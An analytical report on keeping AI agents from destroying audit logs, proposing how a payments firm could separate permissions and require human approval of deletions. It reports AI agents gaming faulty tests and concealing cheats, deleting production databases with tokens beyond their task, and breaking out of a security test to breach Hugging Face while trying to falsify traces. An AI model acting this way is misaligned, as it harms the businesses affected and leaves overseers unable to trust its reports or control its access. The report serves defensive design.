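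Graber acknowledges the model's limits. He says the result about unreachable records is nearly true by definition, because agents in the model attack only to reach the record. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs. The first version of the model failed to reproduce several features of the Hugging Face intrusion, and in the version that fits best, the agents do not influence one another. The model identifies which security measure the outcome depends on, but it can't show how often agents reason this way.

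### What happened when a model could edit its own transcript

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, on programming exercises whose tests contained a deliberate error or contradiction. No correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Each agent worked in a sandbox while software outside the sandbox kept a signed record of every tool call. Sonnet cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Opus in 5 of 180 and Haiku in 2 of 120, always by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case.

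Warnings reduced the cheating. On one set of 60 exercises, Sonnet cheated 22 times without a warning and 6 times when its instructions included the sentence "This session is recorded." Ghosh then gave it an extra tool for running commands and falsely described it as unrecorded. If the warning had only taught Sonnet to cheat where it believed it was unrecorded, it should have started cheating through the new tool. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 exercises, and never through that tool.

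These results only partly fit the economists' picture. The prospect of a record did reduce violations, but the remaining ones did not move to the tool described to Sonnet as unrecorded, though Sonnet may not have believed that description. When Sonnet was warned instead that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, the share of cheats that Ghosh classed as stealthy rose from 15 of 41 to 8 of 9. Gans and Holden's model would predict a rise, but this one rests on only nine cheats, and Ghosh treats it with caution. Cheating fell the most, to 1 in 60, when Sonnet was told not to write special cases for tests, with no mention of an observer. Ghosh says the data cannot show whether Sonnet was weighing its chances of being caught or simply following a clearer instruction.

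The tampering test was a pilot with 40 runs. Sonnet could write to the folder that held its transcript, and in half of the runs it was told in its instructions where the transcript was and that a reviewer would read it. Sonnet never touched the file, and none of its commands named the folder. Ghosh concludes that it "did not look, rather than looked and refrained."

This is weak evidence against the fear that a model will tamper whenever it can. Even with no tampering in 40 runs, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Only one of the 40 runs contained a cheat, so Sonnet had very little to cover up. The pilot therefore hardly tested Graber's situation, in which the agent has already broken a rule and expects someone to check.

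The pilot also compared two ways of finding problems. An AI judge read the agent's transcripts and reports, while a program applied fixed rules to the protected record. They caught different things:

| Event | AI judge | Protected record |
|---|---|---|
| One special-case cheat | Caught | Missed, because the rules looked for copied test values |
| One attempt to reach the network | Missed | Caught by a traffic counter outside the sandbox |
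| Five reports that claimed success before Sonnet had run the tests | Missed all five | Flagged one at first, and all five after Ghosh corrected faults in the program |

Sonnet later corrected all five reports without prompting. The network attempt was probably an automatic check for updates.

The judge caught all 55 cheats in a larger set from the main experiments, while fixed rules applied to the protected record caught 27. The judge did just as well when it read only the agent's final report, because every agent that had cheated admitted it when asked to write one. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A firm could therefore learn most of what it wanted to know about this kind of cheating by asking the agent.

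The protected record was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs across the experiments, Sonnet changed a test, ran it and restored the original. The final files looked untouched, and only the record of tool calls showed the change. Ghosh also ran a demonstration with scripted agents, which involve no AI model. A keyword-based judge caught one script sending a stolen credential out of the sandbox. When another script did the same and then altered its own transcript, the judge missed it, although the signed record still contained the evidence.

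The two methods therefore work best together, and Ghosh recommends giving the judge the protected record to read. Ghosh wrote the signing software, so he has an interest in the result. The experiments covered only one kind of exercise and one company's models, and the AI judge was itself Sonnet.

### Does an agent have to intend to conceal anything?

One objection is that current agents rarely try to hide what they did, so a rule against it solves a problem that hardly exists. The table of probabilities earlier in this section partly supports this objection. If an agent erases only 1% of the entries that would expose it, the chance of a violation behind a clean log rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, and few firms would reorganise their permissions over such a small increase.

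Entries can also disappear without any intent to deceive, and the calculation is the same. Suppose the payments firm's disk fills up during a release, and the release agent deletes old logs to free space. The reviewer still loses the same evidence. Such accidents may be more common when a release goes wrong, because the agent then has failed attempts to clean up. If so, the missing entries will tend to be the ones investigators need.

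The intention can also come from someone else. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a task that involved reading text with a hidden instruction to commit a violation unless it saw an audit notice. The model's violation rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when there was no notice. This effect was modest, and it disappeared when the instruction relied on subtler signs of an audit. The study did not establish that a model would exploit an audit notice without being told to. But an attacker who can get text in front of an agent can give it such an instruction. Using only messages, Pirch and colleagues, whose log test appears above, got three of the four agents they studied to tamper with their logs.

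Pressure to reach a target can also lead an agent to break rules without being told to. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. They had 20 commercial AI models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to maximise profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents invented company policies to refuse refunds, and some colluded with competitors to fix prices. An agent that invents a policy to avoid paying a refund is already giving a false account of its business, although none of this misconduct involved logs.

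*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) comes closer to showing concealment. Its agents also cheated under pressure to earn rewards. Those that cheated almost always recognised the conflict in their written reasoning, and a third of them considered whether they would be caught. The paper concludes that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard. Ghosh's agents confessed every time, but he had asked them to include anything the user should know. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the researchers recorded every action where the agents could not alter it, so the experiment shows that some agents think about detection, but not what they would do with an editable log.

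Agents can also get better at avoiding detection if reviewers explain what they caught. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), reviewers gave agents feedback between attempts for up to five rounds. According to Graber, agents that received feedback on a caught attempt were more likely to evade the next review. A firm that corrects its agent after each failed audit may therefore be teaching it what the auditors look for.

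The objection also depends on knowing that tampering is rare. Ghosh had a second record that Sonnet could not reach, so he could report that Sonnet never touched its transcript. If the release agent can edit the payments firm's only log, the firm cannot check whether the agent does so.

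## What have incidents with real agents shown?

In most of the well-known incidents so far, agents accidentally destroyed business data and backups. These incidents are relevant to audit records only by analogy, though a credential that can delete a database can often also delete a log. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant, because investigators had to work out from surviving records what a large group of agents had done.

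### Accidental destruction

Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* reports that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze evidently did not limit the agent's permissions.

DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, lost its course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by its founder (writing as alexeyondata), describes what happened. He was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and tracks it in an inventory called the state file. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He stopped the agent and told it to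 delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and then ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. It also deleted the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. The founder could see no backup in his AWS console, but AWS's support staff found one on their side and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

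The agent could do this because the founder let it run Terraform with rights over the whole platform, including the backups. He blames himself, and agents no longer run his Terraform commands. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and an automatic process restores one every night and checks that the database works. He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that a command can still switch it off. The protection would stop a mistaken deletion, but not one by a person or agent who has the same credentials and switches it off first.

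The state file shows one way an editable record can do harm, although it is not an audit record. Terraform's deletions were correct according to that file, which the agent had been free to replace.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token, which authorizes a program to use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account.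 With one call, the agent deleted the live database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply, lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says that a project token can be limited to one environment. Railway concedes that its token screens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be partly right, because those tokens restrict where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do there. A token for the staging environment would have kept the agent away from the live database, but a token for the live environment might still have let it delete everything there, even if Crane needed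 the token only for domains.

The payments firm's release agent has the same problem, because its administrator credentials cover the log store too.

Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but offered no such period for deletions through its application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway knew about the difference before Crane's agent made its call. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

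Published accounts differ on how much of PocketOS's data came back, mainly because some predate the recovery. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April said three months of reservations were gone and the firm was running on an old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, still lists "significant data loss". But according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, learning of the problem. Cooper confirmed this.

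Leib calls that Sunday the day after the incident, but it was two days after. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's message dated Monday 27 April, which a time zone difference could explain. Abdelwahab writes that the customer recovered "all their data". Crane confirms the recovery in the statements Leib quotes, but doesn't say whether it was complete. The best reading is that the agent deleted the data on 24 April and Railway restored it, apparently in full, on 26 April or early on the 27th.

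Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up its own. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion made backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so it isn't entirely clear which copy Railway used, but the agent's call had not destroyed it. DataTalks.Club also recovered its data from a copy that only the provider could see. Neither founder had arranged for such a copy, and a firm that loses its logs cannot count on its provider having one.

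Railway then made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, the same as those deleted through the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). This is soft deletion, which hides an item at once but erases it only after a set period. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives.

Soft deletion reduces the damage without changing who can delete data. It works well for a database, because people notice quickly when one disappears. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Nobody at the payments firm would notice missing logs until a customer complained or an auditor asked for them, and by then a 48-hour recovery window would probably have closed.

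The records of the PocketOS incident survived. In ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane shows an interviewer the agent's session log and the deletion event in his Railway dashboard. Many news reports had instead quoted the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The agent wrote this after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, and it may have little to do with what caused the deletion. ServiceNow's advice to rely on session logs is sound, though the company has an interest in giving it because it sells software for controlling agents.

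### How agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments and were not meant to have internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

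The agents left one another messages in Artifactory and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that serve datasets to users. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

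OpenAI had granted only some of the authority that the agents used. It gave many of its test environments the same Artifactory credential, which let agents write to the store and use it as a message board without exploiting a security flaw. Sharing the credential also made it harder to tell one agent's activity from another's. But on 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, and then created administrator accounts for themselves. Later they obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials, which let them issue new ones at will.

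This is a serious problem for any rule that divides powers between accounts. If the payments firm let only a log custodian's account delete logs, an agent that could issue its own credentials could act as the custodian. The firm would need to keep the logs on a separate system that does not accept credentials from the agent's system.

An agent also put its own container image, a packaged program, in Artifactory under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload ran the image. If one had, a log that listed programs only by name would have shown the trusted program, which could have misled investigators.

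### What survived, and who held it

Agent activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage before bringing a rebuilt version into service. Preserving the storage probably helped investigators later, because OpenAI's timeline lists events on the old version back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to it.

In a larger response on 20 July, OpenAI disabled the 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It arranged to preserve, and then remove, files that the agents had placed on an outside storage service (called Organization 1 in the report). It also reinstalled the software on compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage. Reinstalling a machine normally destroys the evidence on it unless someone copies the evidence first, so people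 trying to stop an attack quickly may also be deciding what investigators can read later. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had carried out most of the intrusion, but kept it in restricted storage. Having the exact model could let investigators rerun some of the events.

Neither company knew from its own records that the two were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from the outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Because the companies had kept their records separately, the match is strong evidence that the incidents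 were the same. If the agents had wiped OpenAI's records, Hugging Face would still have had a lead to the source.

Hugging Face's reconstruction also had gaps. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the reconstruction's daily totals add up to 17,613 recovered actions, the first on 9 July. This is a minimum, because it excludes any actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

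Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also examined the behaviour of about 1,200 agents, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state in the opening of their report (in beSpacific, 2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They worked without payment (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*), and Hall and Thompson estimate that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to read the transcripts. Few companies could expect that much outside help after an incident.

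Even so, the investigators read OpenAI's records on OpenAI's premises. Hugging Face's separate records let outsiders check what happened on its own systems. But everyone depended on OpenAI, which had run the agents, to learn what the agents wrote to one another and why they acted.

The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's findings, reported that the agents were looking for test answers in the company's datasets, and OpenAI also describes them as searching for solutions. According to noze, METR concluded that they wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. These motives can overlap, and either would explain why the agents broke into a company that hosts test data. A list of commands would look much the same under either motive, so an investigator also needs the transcripts.

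Some agents also tried to falsify traces of their work. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but it can't rule out that unnoticed attempts succeeded.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They closed the flaws they knew about, and the cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The managers responsible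 for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

As at Barings, accurate information reached people who could have acted on it. Separate custody of the logs would not have helped with this part of the failure.

Most of OpenAI's changes concern containment and monitoring. It removed the shared credential from new research workloads, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. High-risk code must run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. It has also expanded the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more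 than a day before the breach, but it made the estimate knowing what to look for.

The rule that a workload may not change its own limits rests on the same principle as separating authority over records from authority over deployments. However, the published plan does not apply this principle to records. It does not specify who may delete agents' transcripts or how long OpenAI must keep them.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

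The cases are self-selected, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents destroy data. Crane published his story while still angry with Railway, and the founder of DataTalks.Club wrote up his own mistake as a lesson for others. Danilchenko counts four destroyed production systems in ten months, and a reader commented on the article that most teams would not publish even one such incident. A firm that recovers its data quietly has little reason to tell anyone.

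Lost records are likely to be even more under-reported than lost databases. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents destroy 100 databases and 100 sets of logs in a year. Owners notice all the missing databases but only five of the missing sets of logs, and one in ten owners who notice a loss publishes what happened. The public would hear of about ten lost databases but probably at most one lost set of logs.

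People noticed something wrong early in each of these incidents. The course platform went down, car rental firms had customers at the counter but no bookings, and Hugging Face detected an intruder. If the payments firm's release agent deleted the log of a release that seemed to work, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and there would be no incident to report. The lack of such a case here is therefore not evidence that agents rarely erase audit records undetected.

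## Which permissions have to be held apart?

The agents at PocketOS and in OpenAI's test did damage with access that nobody had meant to give them. The payments firm's release agent also has too much access, because it runs on administrator credentials that can empty the log store. To fix this, the firm has to decide which permissions each party needs for its job, and then do the harder work of checking that nobody can get other permissions indirectly.

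### A permission table for the payments firm

Seven parties have something to do with releases or their records:

- The release agent tests and ships software.
- The operator is the engineer who runs the agent.
- The log collector is a program that takes in events from the agent's tools and the cloud platform and writes them to the log store.
- The records custodian looks after the log store.
- The approver accepts or refuses the custodian's requests to destroy something.
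- The auditor reads the logs to check on everyone else.
- The cloud administrator manages the firm's accounts and machines.

This is what each of them may do to records. "With approval" means that the custodian can act only after the approver agrees.

| Party | Append | Read | Edit | Archive or delete | Change retention | Switch recording off | Control keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Via collector | Its own recent entries | No | No | No | No | No |
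| Operator | Via collector | The agent's logs | No | No | No | No | No |
| Log collector | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Records custodian | Via collector | Labels and dates | No | With approval | With approval | With approval | With approval |
| Approver | Via collector | Entries in a request | No | Approves only | Approves only | Approves only | Approves only |
| Auditor | Via collector | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
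| Cloud administrator | Via collector | No | No | No | No | No | No |

And this is what they may do to deployments:

| Party | Start, stop or roll back | Change code or settings | Grant access | Call live tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Payments service only | Approved releases only | No | Listed tools only |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | No | Through the agent |
| Log collector | No | No | No | No |
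| Records custodian | Collector only, with approval | Collector only, with approval | No | No |
| Approver | No | No | No | No |
| Auditor | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes, except to the log store | In emergencies |

Each time the release agent calls a tool, the tool reports the call to the collector, which writes the entry, so the agent cannot leave an entry out or word it to its own advantage. The agent can also send notes, which the collector labels as the agent's own account. It can read its recent entries to find out which step it reached after a failed release, but nothing in its job requires changing them. The operator needs the same logs to find faults in the agent. The collector doesn't need to read old entries. An attacker who took over the collector could add false entries or stop adding true ones, but could not remove earlier ones.

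Nobody can edit an entry. Corrections go in as new entries, as in Clark and Wilson's append-only log.

The custodian has to know what the store holds and how old it is, but needs only labels and dates for that. The custodian also runs the collector, because a release team that ran it could switch it off. The approver has to read the entries in a deletion request to judge it, but she has no power to carry out the deletion. The auditor has to be able to read everything but doesn't need to be able to change any of it.

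The cloud administrator is the hardest party to restrict because her job is to grant access, and she could grant herself any of it. The firm therefore keeps the log store in a separate cloud account where she has no rights.

Five of the seven parties are normally people, but a small firm doesn't need five new employees. The operator and the cloud administrator both work on deployments, so one engineer could do both jobs. The custodian and the approver have to be two other people. The auditor checks both deletions and releases, so she should not have approved any of them. The firm could hire her from outside.

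### Why a ban on deletion is too narrow

A firm that wants to protect its logs has to control more than the permissions with "delete" in their names. Someone can also destroy a record by shortening its retention period, switching recording off or deleting its encryption key. The firm has to control the power to grant permissions as well.

A quarterly access review would probably miss an engineer who gave herself the right to delete logs and removed it a few minutes later.

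The rule should therefore be defined by the effect on the record. No one who can change a deployment should be able to alter its records or make them incomplete or unreadable.

### Effective authority

An identity is anything a system can give permissions to, such as a person's account, an agent or a program. Its effective authority is everything it can do through its own permissions, the roles it can take on and the credentials it can read. This includes roles it can use only indirectly, by changing the instructions that another program carries out.

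In symbols, let A(x) be the permissions that identity x has directly, including any it can grant itself. Let y₁ to yₙ be all the identities that x can act as, whether directly or by way of one another. The effective authority of x is then

E(x) = A(x) ∪ A(y₁) ∪ … ∪ A(yₙ)

where ∪ combines the sets. Let D be the set of permissions that change a deployment, and R the set of permissions that can destroy its records. R has to include editing, shortening retention, switching recording off and destroying keys. The rule is that no single identity's effective authority includes both changing deployments and destroying their records:

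E(x) ∩ D = ∅ or E(x) ∩ R = ∅, for every identity x

The symbol ∩ means the permissions that two sets share, and ∅ means there are none. If one agent has several accounts, the firm has to treat them as one identity.

Microsoft recommends a similar analysis in its July 2026 guidance on agent permissions. Its example is an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they can allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft says the problem grows when a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data, later wants it to repair what it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role.

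### An agent with no permission to delete

Suppose that, before drawing up the tables, the payments firm had only replaced the agent's administrator credentials with narrower ones. The agent could then edit and start the release pipeline, a series of automatic steps that tests and ships software. It could also read its own log entries, but it would have no permission to delete anything.

The pipeline runs under a service account, which is an identity that programs use. When a release adds a new service, the pipeline creates a log group for it in CloudWatch and sets the retention period to 400 days. The engineer who built the pipeline therefore gave the service account permission to set retention periods, but did not limit it to new log groups.

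Some months later the agent is asked to reduce cloud costs. It finds that old logs take up a lot of storage and adds a pipeline step that sets their retention period to seven days. The service account has permission to do this, so the step succeeds. CloudWatch then deletes up to 393 days of entries. The agent has not stolen a credential or bypassed a control, and the platform's record of the change may show only the service account's name.

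The agent can act as the service account because it can edit what the account runs. Its effective authority therefore includes both shipping software and destroying the logs. The firm can fix this by moving the power over retention to a new account that the custodian controls:

| Identity | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Edits and starts the pipeline | Edits and starts the pipeline |
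| Pipeline service account | Ships software, creates log groups, sets retention | Ships software, asks for new log groups |
| Custodian's log-creation account | Does not exist | Creates log groups with a fixed period of 400 days |
| Agent's effective authority | Shipping software and shortening retention | Shipping software only |

The pipeline can send the new account the name of a service but not a retention period. The account's code has to be stored where neither the agent nor its operator can edit it, or the agent could cause the same loss by changing it.

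Stopping the agent from editing the pipeline would not have been enough, because the service account and every engineer who could edit the pipeline would each still have broken the rule alone. Having a colleague review each pipeline change would help, but the reviewer could easily overlook one line about retention.

If the service account can create roles, it could create one with power over retention and then use it. A permission boundary, which caps the permissions a role can have, would prevent this. AWS lists the lack of such a boundary as one sign of the lowest level on its scale for managing agents' access.

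This calculation can only include the routes the firm knows about. Crane had left his powerful token in a file unrelated to the agent's task, and a permission inventory might well have missed it. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two staff members, warns that firms often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and even logs. It adds that agents may find orphaned credentials, which no one manages anymore, and use them to gain more access. So even permission to read a log can increase someone's effective authority. The collector should remove credentials from entries before it writes them, and short-lived tokens limit the harm from any it misses.

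Software flaws also create routes. The agents in OpenAI's test used a flaw to turn a shared credential into an administrator's, which nobody could have predicted from a list of permissions. If the firm finds that nobody has both powers, it has shown only that there is no known route to having both.

### Giving each agent its own identity

When an agent works under a person's account, it can use all of that person's permissions, and the log can make its actions look like theirs. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* gives the example of an agent that uses a salesperson's token to fetch customer data. In the log, it looks as though she fetched the data herself. Auth0, which sells identity software, recommends logging the approval as a separate event and giving the approval and the action the same run number.

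Microsoft recommends that the log name the agent, the role it used and any person on whose behalf it acted. Without these details, an investigation can stall even if every entry survives, because nobody can tell who authorised the action. Microsoft also recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. NIST's post calls for unique identifiers and credentials for agents, tied to the user or system that operates them. On AWS's scale, a firm moves above the lowest level when it gives each agent a dedicated role and logs agents' activity separately from people's.

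A separate identity doesn't limit what an agent can do. Enterprise Security Tech reports a warning in recent guidance that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while its actions looked legitimate in the audit log. So the payments firm has to both give its release agent a separate identity and restrict that identity's effective authority.

NIST has not yet turned its advice into a detailed guide. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for comments in a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft consists mostly of questions, including how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and how to make an agent's log tamper-proof. It proposes agents in software deployment pipelines as one use case, which is the payments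 firm's situation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The centre has released a summary of them and is still collecting comments to inform a project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a community organisation for software security, is further along. It has reached a stable first version with 191 requirements, all meant to be testable and sorted into three levels by how much assurance a system needs. Its section on the identity of agents and the orchestrators that direct them requires that an agent's identity credentials "rotate on a defined schedule", meaning that the firm regularly replaces them. Rotation limits how long a stolen credential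 works, but not what it can do in the meantime. Even if the firm had replaced the credentials of the pipeline's service account every day, the account could still have shortened the retention period.

### Enforcement outside the model

Instructing the payments firm's agent never to touch the logs would protect them only weakly. Pirch and colleagues, who studied OpenClaw and similar agents, explain that the agents keep security guidance in text files that become part of the model's input. The guidance works only if the model follows it, and the researchers note that later text can override it. All four agents they tested also enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. In a conventional operating system, by contrast, the kernel (its protected core) decides whether a program may open a file, and an ordinary program cannot change the decision.

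NIST's post, too, says that guardrails inside the model cannot yet handle all of agents' security problems. It points to a standard way for software to check with an external service whether an action is allowed. Microsoft warns against relying on prompts instead of hard limits on access, and recommends that every tool and service check the agent's permissions on each call. At the payments firm, the log store should therefore refuse a deletion request from the release agent even if the agent's own software has allowed it.

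How well such checks work in practice is less certain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviewed 89 sources, lists enforcement while an agent is running as one of the main unsolved problems. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is a serious problem for the release agent's work on the payments service, where it needs broad powers and could use them badly. It matters less for records, because the agent needs no power to change them.

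### When agents approve one another

A busy firm may want one agent to approve another's requests. Whether the two agents count as separate parties depends on who controls the approving agent. If the release agent starts a sub-agent and asks it to approve a deletion, the release agent has in effect approved its own request, because it wrote the sub-agent's instructions and chose what to show it. This is true even if the sub-agent has its own credentials and memory.

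An agent can also use another agent's authority without controlling that agent. If the custodian has an AI assistant with her permissions, the release agent could ask it to clear out some old logs. An assistant that complied would be what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that checking the assistant's credential is not enough. The log store also has to check that the right person authorised this particular action. If it cannot, the firm should count the assistant's permissions as part of the release agent's effective authority.

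Even agents with different owners may not be independent. Suppose agents A and B each wrongly approve 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 0.25% of harmful requests. But two agents built on the same model may misread the same sentence or follow the same hidden instruction. If B errs in 60% of the cases where A errs, both approve 3% of harmful requests, 12 times as many. These percentages are invented, and a firm would have trouble measuring the real ones because harmful deletion requests should be rare. Agents can also start to coordinate unexpectedly, as OpenAI's did when they used a package store as a message board.

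It can still be useful to let an agent block deletions. If the agent blocks one by mistake, a person can overrule it, although the firm will have kept some logs for longer than it wanted to, which can cause legal trouble if they contain personal data. If the agent approves one by mistake, the logs may be permanently lost. The payments firm therefore lets agents block deletions but requires a person to approve them.

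### AI auditors need to read and nothing more

AI models can read far more logs than people can, so the payments firm may want one as its auditor. Like a human auditor, it needs only read access to the log. It should write its findings to a separate store, because if it could add comments to the log or reformat it, another party would be able to alter the evidence.

Read-only access is especially important for an AI auditor because logs contain text from untrusted sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an email inbox can give an agent hostile instructions as well as information. A transcript that quotes an email or a web page can do the same. A log might contain an instruction to ignore a violation or delete the entries after it. An auditor with read-only access could still write a false report, but the evidence would remain for someone else to check.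 The firm should also keep the auditor off the internet so that such an instruction can't make it send customer data elsewhere.

### Reading logs quickly during a fault

Engineers have a good reason to resist these restrictions. When the payments service charges customers twice on a Friday evening, the engineer on duty needs the logs within minutes, and the custodian may have gone home. The firm should therefore give the engineer on duty standing permission to read the action log. NIST's post warns that people who get too many approval requests start to accept them without thinking, so requiring approval for every routine read would also make approvers less careful with the requests that matter.

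Full transcripts are more sensitive because they can contain customer data. Microsoft recommends time-limited access for cases like this, which gives a person or agent extra permissions for one job and then removes them. The removal has to be automatic because, as Microsoft notes, temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice. The firm could let the engineer open the transcripts for four hours as soon as she enters a reason, and have the auditor review her access the next week.

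Engineers sometimes ask for permission to change logs as well, usually for one of these reasons:

- **To filter or rearrange entries.** The engineer can do this in her own copy, as long as everyone treats the original as the record. The copy may contain customer data, so it should expire too.
- **To record more detail while looking for a fault.** The operator can have permission to increase the level of detail but not to reduce it below the firm's normal level.
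- **To free space on a full disk.** The collector can send entries to the log store as they arrive, so the copies on the release machine are expendable. Nobody then has to touch the originals during an emergency.

The engineer may well ask a coding agent to help find the fault. The agent should read the logs through its own read-only identity, even if she lets it work on the code. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and making repairs. Once the engineer knows what went wrong, the release agent can ship the correction with its usual permissions, and the log of the faulty release stays unchanged.

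## How does independent human approval of a deletion work?

The payments firm's custodian can destroy records only if the approver agrees. An "approve" button would satisfy this rule but protect little without a procedure to stop anyone from adding items to the list after approval, using the same approval twice or pressing the button in the approver's place.

Suppose the firm paused automatic deletion of the release agent's transcripts while it investigated the double charges. The investigation is now over, and about 40,000 transcripts are more than 400 days old. An engineer asks the release agent to cut storage costs, and the agent proposes deleting those transcripts. Anyone at the firm, including an agent, can propose a deletion, but only the custodian can turn the proposal into a request.

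| Step | What it stops someone from doing alone |
|---|---|
| Software fixes the list of items and computes a digest of it | Adding or swapping items after the approval |
| Software checks the list against legal holds and open incidents | Deleting evidence that an investigation still needs |
| A person who neither made the request nor answers for the deployment reviews it | Approving their own request, or the loss of evidence about their own system |
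| The request lapses if nobody replies | Getting a deletion through while the approver is away |
| The approval works once, for that digest only | Reusing an old approval for a new deletion |
| A separate account carries out the deletion | Deleting items directly, without a request |
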